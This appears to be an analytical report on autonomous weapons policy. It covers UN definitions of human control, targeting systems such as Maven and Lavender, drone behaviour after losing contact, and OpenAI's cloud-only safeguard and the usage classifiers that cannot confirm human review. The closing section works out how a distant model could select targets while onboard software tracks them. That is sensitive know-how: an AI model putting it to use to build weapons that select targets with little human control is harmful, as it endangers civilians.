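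On the last day the chair took much the same approach. He said a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the weapon still meets the definition.

| What people decide before the attack | Does the weapon fall under paragraph 25? |
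|---|---|
| One particular vehicle | No |
| A particular convoy or formation | No |
| Three vehicles in different places, each picked out by a person | Unclear; Norway's reasoning suggests yes |
| Any tank of a certain model within an area | Yes |
| One particular vehicle, which the weapon may search for over several days | Probably not, though Brazil wanted it included |

Brazil raised the last case. Missiles that need no guidance after launch have existed for decades, but they fly only briefly, so the crew has a good idea of the conditions in which they will strike. A loitering munition can search for one target for hours or days, and those conditions can change completely in that time. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people determined the time and circumstances of the attack as well as the target.

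The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine circumstances such as the weather or the enemy's movements, and proposed that personnel take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose. China objected that weapons that wait for a trigger have existed since the First World War, and that their users cannot know when they will engage either. A strict time condition would bring many of these non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Israel thought that the person had already made the critical judgment by choosing the target.

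The understandings the chair recorded set no limit on how long a weapon may search. The swarm sent after a tank formation would therefore not meet the definition at first, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether it did once the tanks scattered.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

For weapons within the definition, the December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the draft was more specific about how to meet the requirement. States were to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously.

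Such limits let people exercise control before an attack. In the drone example, a commander could restrict the system to armoured vehicles inside the marked area, for 30 minutes and at most two strikes. The time limit reduces the chance that civilians enter the area between the commander's last check and a strike. The cap on strikes limits the harm from errors, because a recognition model that mistakes buses for troop carriers can cause no more than two mistaken strikes. A commander can choose these limits, but the drone or the software at headquarters has to enforce them.

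Other measures applied to different parts of the system. The weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during operation, which is largely a requirement on the model and the software around it. People had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, which depends on a working data link, or the weapon needed a way to destroy or disable itself, which can be built into the platform. A responsible chain of command had to oversee its use, and a human had to assess the legal obligations. These measures were all addressed to states, so they would affect a company that supplied the model or the drone only through its government or its contracts.

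Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft called for human control without banning weapons that inherently lack it. Under that draft, a state could argue that it had taken suitable measures for almost any weapon.

In August 2026 the chair suggested "control and human judgment" instead, because some delegations found "human" directly before "control" ambiguous. The order matters because a timer or a map boundary in the software can control a weapon while nobody is watching it. The United States welcomed the change for roughly this reason. Its delegate said that automated controls had carried out human judgments for decades, and that the group had never agreed on the term "human control". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accepted that people need not control a weapon constantly and directly, but insisted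 that control is something humans exercise.

The chair also proposed dropping the limit on the number of engagements. He saw no consensus for the limit and thought that limits on the scale of an operation would cover the same concern. Türkiye supported him, arguing that a number fixed in advance makes little sense when many platforms operate together. Stop Killer Robots replied that a system able to undertake unlimited engagements seemed "neither lawful or acceptable". A swarm makes counting harder, but a commander can still cap the total number of strikes, so Türkiye's argument supports a flexible limit better than no limit.

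On 3 September, during the final two days, the chair also removed a paragraph whose December version told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected treaty language such as "shall", while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal.

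Delegates described the other cuts the following week at a preparatory meeting for the convention's Review Conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil and Norway regretted the removal of the requirements that autonomous weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. Norway also regretted that human authorisation for material changes to a weapon's mission and targets was left out of the report. France said that legal reviews of modified systems, among other subjects, needed more work. Austria blamed a few delegations for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute.

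The report still affirms that control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law, that people remain responsible, and that states need to reduce bias in these systems. But many of the lost provisions would have required the machine itself to have particular properties. Without them, the report relies more on governments and commanders to decide what adequate control involves.

### Türkiye's reservations and the dispute over a treaty

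Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded a long list of reservations. It regards the report as a technical reference that creates no new obligations, and it does not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty. In passages that use the word "must", Türkiye accepts the word only for duties it already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and does not accept that these passages reflect settled custom binding on every state. It called paragraph 25 descriptive and open to later revision.

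Two of the reservations concern how the parts of a weapon work. Türkiye wants weapons to still be allowed to operate autonomously, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. It also stated that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. If a treaty kept that condition, foreign inspectors would have little way to check a model directly and would have to judge it by how the finished weapon behaved.

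Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to decide its form. The United States also treats control and judgment as ways of carrying out existing law, with no legal status of their own. It was keener than Russia to continue the technical work, and proposed several years of talks, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. India likewise wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

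Singapore's delegate gave a more practical reason for caution, arguing that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed outside it. Ukraine had similarly reminded delegates during the group's last week that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on whether states were ready to accept it.

Supporters of a treaty thought they had enough text to begin negotiating. Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the convention's African parties, and both wanted negotiations based on the expert group's draft. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in favour of this in August, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, a slim majority. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve issues that had remained open after ten years of talks.

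The ICRC also wanted negotiations, but with stricter rules than those in the draft. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose "target profile" represents people. A target profile is the description a weapon uses to recognise what to attack. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers at significant risk. This rule would deal more directly with the weapon's internal workings than most of the draft, because a reviewer could look for the profile in the weapon's software.

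The ICRC's other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target when a commander launches the weapon but be back in civilian use, and therefore protected, when the weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to change in this way. The restriction would therefore partly address Brazil's worry about long searches without requiring anyone to set the time of an attack.

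### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the group's work. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), who plainly favours a treaty, describes the week in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported doing it in one year. By Thursday evening the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

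During Friday night, the supporters first gave up the word "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning they were offering to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write this instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Only afterwards will the parties decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reports that they failed to agree on treaty negotiations because major military powers, including Russia and the United States, were opposed and preferred voluntary norms. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus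 rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, criticised the mandate as diluted.

The group can reopen paragraph 25 when it resumes work, because the paragraph allows for later changes and for including or excluding particular types of system. Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. One possible place is the UN General Assembly, which welcomed the expert group's work in resolution 80/57. No single state has a veto there. A treaty written in the Assembly could use a broader definition, but Russia and the United States could decline to join it.

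## Targeting software that chooses before the weapon is launched

Several armies already have the headquarters software that UN delegates argued about, mostly in a form that recommends targets to people. They use it before anyone launches a weapon, during planning that can take months.

### From raw data to a damage report

Western forces plan most attacks through a cycle that NATO doctrine divides into six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how the cycle works in practice, based on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. It starts with politicians on NATO's governing council, who approve broad kinds of target, such as air defences or supply depots. A commander turns the council's aims into military tasks. Staff then collect data, detect possible targets, nominate some of them, rank them and assign weapons. A commander approves the list, a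 unit carries out the strikes, and staff assess the results.

Software now does much of the collecting and detecting. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven, a programme to bring AI to the armed forces, partly because its analysts could not keep up with the video from drones. They processed only 10 to 15% of it, according to Ekelhof, and spent most of their time counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Image-recognition models now do the first pass and draw a yellow box around each possible target on an analyst's screen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

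To nominate a target, intelligence staff describe what it is, check that their information is still correct, and confirm that the force may lawfully attack it. Software can help by comparing sources. Israel's Habsora system, also known as the Gospel, reportedly checks whether a suspicious telephone is at a particular address before it alerts an analyst. Sari (2026) gives this example in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* but considers judgments about a source's credibility harder to automate.

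Armies reportedly use AI to rank targets too. Assigning a weapon involves working out which munition would have the desired effect and how much it might harm nearby civilians. Computers have helped with both calculations for many years, and newer programs also compare the available aircraft. A commander still has to give approval, usually with a lawyer's advice. Before firing, the crew has to confirm that the object in front of it is the one on the list. Afterwards, software helps staff judge the damage from video and satellite images.

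Targets that appear unexpectedly go through a shorter version of these steps. Sari finds that AI and other software are used at every stage, but finds no existing system that runs the whole sequence.

### Ekelhof's case for looking beyond the trigger

By the time a pilot or a drone fires, other people have usually settled what the target is, why it matters and which weapon to use. Ekelhof therefore objects to limiting debates about human control to the weapon. Target selection takes place over several phases, and much of it doesn't directly involve a weapon. A program that selects which footage an analyst sees, or labels a person "hostile", can change who ends up on the target list.

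A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. Specialists may overrate their own share, but research on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan also found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not just on the drone.

Analysts may make better decisions when software shows them more of the battlefield, and Ekelhof doesn't claim that software inevitably weakens human control. Ekelhof's argument applies mainly to planned attacks and doesn't cover defensive guns such as the Phalanx, whose crews have little time to plan.

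Locating control so early is risky. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach in which commanders exercise human control at the planning stage as overly permissive. The approach has the same weakness as treating a commander's authority as human judgment, since somebody always plans the operation. Ekelhof's account is a good reason to examine the earlier steps, but the last one still matters.

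### Delta: a shared map in Ukraine

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. Delta now combines data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Soldiers use it to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe, and watch live video that AI has analysed.

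Delta therefore collects data and helps people detect targets, and the paper gives no example of it choosing one. A typical strike with a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. But US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in one network. If he is right, Ukraine already has most of the connections it would need to let software assign targets to drones.

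### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, covers more of the process. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a target that AI has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. The software ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. A Pentagon official said this work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

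Maven has made targeting much faster. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The United States used Maven to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures reported by Vision of Humanity. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed, so the public does not know how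 often the software was wrong.

Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Maven users could reach through Palantir's software. The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps operators work with Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Both accounts can be true if "the system" meant Maven as a whole. A former technology chief for Maven, quoted by CSIS, describes a somewhat larger role for language models, in which they find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Maven's image recognition is older than its language model, so a rule that applied only to Claude would not cover target detection.

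On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, reported by Defense One, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. Defense One concludes that Maven let the Americans choose targets faster than they could verify them.

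That may be right, but the reported facts show only that a record was years out of date and nobody caught it. They do not show that an AI model picked the school, and a slower process that relied on the same record could have led to the same mistake. A faster process would still have left less time to compare the record with recent satellite images. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the exercises it cites measured output and staff numbers, and Minab is a reason to want evidence on errors too.

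### Lavender: two accounts of the same software

Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham (2024), for the +972 Magazine and Local Call investigation *‘Lavender’*, that a system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for those characteristics in data on most of Gaza's population. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and people above it became potential targets. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of these people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use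 of the list. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked person entered the family home.

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the person was a man, and then had permission to bomb, subject to an estimate of civilian harm. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

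An estimate of 3,700 people marked by mistake (10% of 37,000) would be unreliable because it applies the sample's error rate to the list at its peak. When officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, which added police and civil defence workers to the list. The error rate was probably higher at those times than in the sample. The 90% accuracy figure also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

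The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes most of this. The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm.

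The army and the officers may disagree partly because the army is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. The army's denial that it uses any prediction is harder to accept, because in a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people take the decisions, and he did not name Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

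Later reporting has supported one of the most serious claims. In December 2024 the New York Times found that, within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army had begun to permit harm to up to 20 civilians in a strike on a relatively low-level member, according to *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a summary by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that an army database listed about 8,900 militants killed by May 2025, which implies that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. That share covers the whole campaign and includes many civilians who died because they were near somebody the army meant to kill, so it does not measure Lavender's accuracy.

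Lawyers and critics have since focused on how meaningful the approvals were. In September 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org discussed an analysis that found Lavender in violation of the laws of war (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026)). Ben Daniel (2026), a fierce critic of the war, notes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the army, by its own count, attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that a signature on each strike reveals very little when software produces thousands of targets. None of these later reports establishes how often Lavender marked the wrong person.

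### Why a recommendation is not a weapon

Lavender does not clearly meet the main definitions of an autonomous weapon, even if everything the officers said is true. According to Sari, states generally define a weapon as something that its makers or users intend for injuring people or damaging objects. A weapon system also includes whatever the weapon directly needs to work, such as a launcher, sensors or a control computer. Every definition put to the UN expert group has also required the system to engage a target, which means using force. When software recommends a target, at least one person acts between the recommendation and the use of force, so Sari places such software in a separate category, decision-support systems.

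Even a 20-second approval would count as selecting the target under the Pentagon's directive. The UN definition is slightly more open to argument, because it requires people to have determined the target. A lawyer could argue that someone who only checked a target's sex did not determine the target, but no government has to read the text that way.

The talks therefore cover less than what worries the public. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, which mostly fall outside the UN definition. Private rules can have the same limit. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but that restriction would not obviously apply to Maven while a person orders each strike.

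The ICRC and the Geneva Academy also treat decision-support systems separately, as tools that help people in the chain of command decide. Sari reports that the ICRC, in its work on autonomous weapons, holds that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. That principle would be demanding for recommendation software as well. An analyst who treats a high Lavender score as proof that a man is a fighter has let the software make a legal assessment, even though the analyst signs the approval.

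According to NOTUS, the US Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the planning includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". This rule would cover Maven without classifying it as a weapon. Ekelhof recommends that governments assess human control over the entire targeting process and learn from projects such as Maven while still introducing them.

### The CSIS proposal

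In July 2026 Bondar and Mande proposed counting any agent as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition would cover software that commands a munition as well as an agent "embodied in a munition". They use "agent" for anything that can select and engage targets in this way, not only for a language model with tools.

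They start from the Pentagon's functional definition, which they argue people still read as if it covered only drones and missiles. If a command program picks a vehicle and orders a drone to hit it, the program has selected and engaged a target, just as a missile with its own seeker does. In the drone strike described earlier, the proposal would cover the headquarters software when nobody intervenes, without anyone having to decide whether the program and the drone form one system. If a person has to approve the target before the drone can attack, the proposal would not cover the software, and neither does the current directive.

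The paper's next sentence would apply the directive to any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include Maven, Lavender and much other software, whether or not a person approves the strike. Bondar and Mande treat this as a consequence of their definition, but it is a different and far wider rule.

The paper calls for the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in training and exercises, and to build government-owned software that can direct drones from any manufacturer. It also calls for systematic evaluation of where the AI fails. It argues against slowing autonomous weapons down, because Russia is learning from every engagement and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". A wider definition fits these proposals if it brings testing to software that the Pentagon means to field anyway. It would also send more programs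 to the senior officials who review autonomous weapons, and the paper does not explain how they would handle the extra work quickly.

### Would maps and databases become weapons?

One objection to the wider wording is that almost anything an army uses can lead to a kill. Aircraft can't bomb without fuel, so a program that schedules fuel deliveries would qualify, as would a map. If the Pentagon had to review all of these as weapons, reviewers would have little time for the programs that choose targets, and the military services would have a strong reason to ignore the rule.

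Exempting maps and databases by name would not work either. Delta started as a map, and the IDF calls Lavender a database. A test has to be based on what the software produces and what happens to that output next.

One possible test is whether the software's output fixes a particular target. A list of named people does, but a fuel schedule or a map of unit positions doesn't. Maven's weapon-matching tool would count as ordinary software under this test because the user has already chosen the target, although a bad match could still kill bystanders. The target record in the Minab case did fix a target, but as far as the reports show, people designated it and the database stored their choice. The test should therefore apply only to choices that software generates. Stale records need a different rule, such as a duty to check them against recent images before a strike.

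Another test is whether a person independently checks the software's choice before the attack. That person would need evidence other than the software's output, enough time to use it, and authority to reject the target. Confirming that a target is male doesn't check whether he is a militant. Looking up the school again in the same outdated database would not have been an independent check.

Applied together, the tests separate most of the cases:

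| Software | Does it generate a particular target? | Independent check before the strike? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel planning or a map of positions | No | Not needed | Ordinary software |
| Maven's weapon-matching tool | No, the user has chosen | Not needed for target choice | Ordinary software, with accuracy tests |
| Lavender, as the army describes it | No, it organises intelligence | Yes, by an analyst | Decision support |
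| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Yes | No | Rules for systems that select targets |
| Headquarters software that orders a strike itself | Yes | No | Autonomous weapon system, together with the drone |

These tests would miss some of what worried Ekelhof. A program that hides footage of one street and shows footage of another never names a target, but it affects which targets analysts find. Extending the rule to every program that filters information would raise the same objection again, so testing is probably a better way to handle filtering than the definition of a weapon.

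The check is also easy to fake. An army could add an approval button and claim an exemption, but experiments on over-reliance on software suggest that the button alone would be little evidence of real review. Inspectors would need records of what evidence the reviewers saw, how long they spent and how many targets they rejected. Even with those records, inspectors could not classify the software once, at purchase, because two brigades could run the same program on the same data and only the one that had stopped checking its targets would fall under the stricter rules.

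## The data link, and whether it matters where the model runs

Software at headquarters can choose targets for a drone only while the two are connected. The data link sends the drone's video, position and condition to headquarters, and sends back orders about where to fly, what to attack, and whether to go ahead or break off. An enemy can jam the link, a hill can block it, or the drone can fly out of range. Sometimes only one direction fails, so a crew may still see the video but be unable to call off the attack.

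### What a drone does without its link

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact. It can go home, wait, finish the attack it has started, or look for another target.

| Behaviour without the link | Who picks the target | Pentagon's directive | UN definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns or lands | Nobody | No attack to classify | No attack to classify |
| Circles until the link returns | The operator, later | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
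| Continues to a vehicle the operator chose | The operator, earlier | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| Searches for another vehicle and attacks it | The drone | Autonomous | Inside |

Several weapons can finish an attack on their own. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the connection. A person flew them until the final dive. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine that completes an attack by itself once a person has picked the target.

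Suppose an operator marks a tank, the link fails, and the tank disappears behind a farm building. If the drone then stops the attack, it has operated as a semi-autonomous weapon throughout. If its software makes it search for similar tanks within two kilometres, it starts to operate as an autonomous weapon at that moment. The operator's actions and the drone's hardware are the same in both cases.

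In principle, the drone's class should not change in flight, because a military service that intends it to search after losing contact should have classified it as autonomous before buying it. The lost-contact setting determines the class even if the link never fails.

Supervised weapons have a different problem. An operator who can stop an attack only over the data link can't stop it when the link fails. The Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene even when the weapon system fails, and it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Read strictly, the definition implies that a supervised weapon should stop attacking when it loses contact, though the directive contains no explicit requirement to do so.

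Losing the data link matters more since the DoD widened its exemptions in 2023. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old exemption for defensive weapons kept people close enough to shut them down by hand. Under the wider exemptions, a weapon that malfunctions while its link is down may have nobody nearby to switch it off.

### Whether the 2012 rule on lost communications survives

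The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to plan for degraded or lost communications. If that happened, the weapon was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could still finish an attack on a tank the operator had chosen, but could not switch to a different one.

The sentence was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, not a ban. Under the directive, weapons that didn't meet those conditions needed approval from senior officials, so a service could have asked permission for a drone that searched for new targets after losing contact.

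The 2023 version leaves the sentence out. For a drone that is meant to search, the result is much the same, because its autonomous mode would normally trigger senior review. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers the wording on autonomous modes a useful clarification. He does not comment on the missing sentence in his notes, which cover the changes he considered most significant.

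The difference matters when nobody intended the weapon to search for a target. A drone might lose its link and its target at about the same time, then lock onto the nearest similar vehicle because of a flaw in its tracking software. The old rule required designers to prevent this. The current directive has only general requirements, such as making weapons robust enough to minimise failures. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which is weaker than prohibiting them.

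The duty to stop or consult an operator when an attack exceeds the commander's limits is stricter. A drone without a link cannot consult anyone, so it has to stop when it exceeds them. But losing the link does not by itself put a drone outside those limits. If it has 20 minutes left and a large area still to cover, the duty may not apply, unless the commander made contact with an operator one of the limits.

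The rule is therefore still a reason for senior review, but no longer a design requirement. This matters because testers could check the old requirement directly by cutting the link on a test range and watching what the drone did. They can still run that test, but the directive no longer states what a semi-autonomous drone must do when the link is cut. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 was an opportunity to restore the sentence.

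### Libya, Operation Spiderweb and the V2U

Three reported cases involve drones that could work without a connection. In each case, there is better evidence of what the drone could do than of who chose its targets.

In 2021 a UN panel reported to the Security Council on the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war. One of these weapons was the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used by Libyan government forces. Just Security writes that the forces used it to identify and attack supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection between operator and drone, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

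The missing connection does not settle the dispute, because an operator could have picked a convoy before the drone lost contact, or the drone could have found the convoy itself. Nor does STM's statement, which describes how the company intends customers to use the drone, since an army can ignore that. The Libya case is reasonable evidence that such weapons worried the UN panel by 2021, but weak evidence that a machine had chosen whom to attack.

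More is known about the human role in Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used quadcopter drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact without a command.

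Under the Pentagon's definitions, these drones would probably be semi-autonomous weapons. Software in that class may prioritise targets within a group an operator has selected, and a particular row of parked bombers is a much clearer group than a tank formation that can scatter. The classification would change if a drone lost its signal before anyone had selected a group and then attacked whatever aircraft it recognised. The published description does not suggest this happened.

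Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. Its sensors and software let it operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. If so, it meets both the Pentagon's definition and the UN's. Ukraine has good reasons to study the V2U, but it also has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Even if the drone can select its own targets, that does not establish how often Russian crews let it do so.

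Transformer takes a different view of the war as a whole, writing that weapons there can find and pursue targets independently, but that none is fully autonomous because people are still involved somewhere in the process. The disagreement is partly about words. A person who launches a V2U towards a town is involved, but has not selected a target in the Pentagon's sense.

A drone's records could resolve cases like these by showing when it locked onto a target and whether the link was working. But a drone that explodes while out of contact usually destroys its records. This makes the US Senate's draft requirement that autonomous weapons record how they select targets hard to meet in practice. Headquarters could at least record what the operator had marked before contact was lost, so that investigators could compare it with what the drone hit.

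### OpenAI's cloud-only safeguard

A contract dispute in early 2026 made the location of a model a policy issue. Engineers call a model that runs on the platform an edge model, and one that runs in a distant data centre a cloud model. OpenAI argued that running its models only in the cloud would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons.

The dispute began with Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

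OpenAI accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but said it had kept three red lines. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* lists them as domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. Under the contract, OpenAI's technology may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each strike, so that clause prohibits very little by itself.

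Much therefore depends on the technical safeguard. According to Transformer, OpenAI reasons that a weapon that makes its own decisions in real time has to carry its model on board, because an enemy could easily cut its connection to a data centre. If OpenAI never supplies a model to run on local devices, nobody can build such a weapon around an OpenAI model. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, said that the company meant its red lines and was not looking for loopholes.

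Anthropic reportedly rejected the premise. The Atlantic, quoted by Transformer, called the distinction between cloud and edge "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can connect drones on the battlefield to each other and to distant data centres. Drones may be built to work without a connection, but armies will want to keep them connected to the most capable models for as long as they can. Transformer adds that drones of the kind already used in Ukraine often run a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer for quick judgments, and everything else in the cloud.

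The Decoder makes the more basic objection that a drone would comply with the cloud-only rule even if an OpenAI model on a server made its targeting decisions with no person involved. Conversely, a Bumblebee carries its software on board, but a person picks its target. Where a model runs determines whether it can keep working when the link is cut, but not whether a person chooses the target.

OpenAI also said that it would run classifiers, programs that check how customers are using its models. According to Transformer, a source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. Headquarters software might send a model the same image and question whether the answer goes to an analyst or a drone.

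### How far a vehicle moves while a distant model answers

OpenAI's argument relies on distant models being too slow or too easily disconnected for combat. Simple arithmetic shows when they would be too slow. Suppose a drone sends an image through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, and a data centre sends its answer back the same way. The signals travel at least 143,000 kilometres, which takes almost half a second at the speed of light. The time the model needs varies much more, so the totals below are assumptions, not measurements of any military system. The example also assumes a vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour and the drone diving at 144.

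| Time for one exchange | Distance the vehicle moves | Distance the diving drone covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds: ground network, fast model | 5 metres | 20 metres |
| 2.5 seconds: satellite link, slower model | 25 metres | 100 metres |
| 30 seconds: model that reasons at length | 300 metres | 1,200 metres |

A distant model would be bad at steering the final dive. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, each correction would be based on an image taken when the drone was 100 metres further back, and the target vehicle would have moved 25 metres since then. The drone needs a model or a simpler tracking program on board for the dive.

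Choosing the target is much less sensitive to delay. The drone's own software can draw a numbered box around every vehicle in view and keep each box on its vehicle from one frame to the next. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle at this speed moves only 33 centimetres between frames. The drone sends one image with the boxes marked, and the distant model sends back a number. If it picks vehicle three, that vehicle is 25 metres further along the road by the time the reply arrives, but the drone has been following it and can attack.

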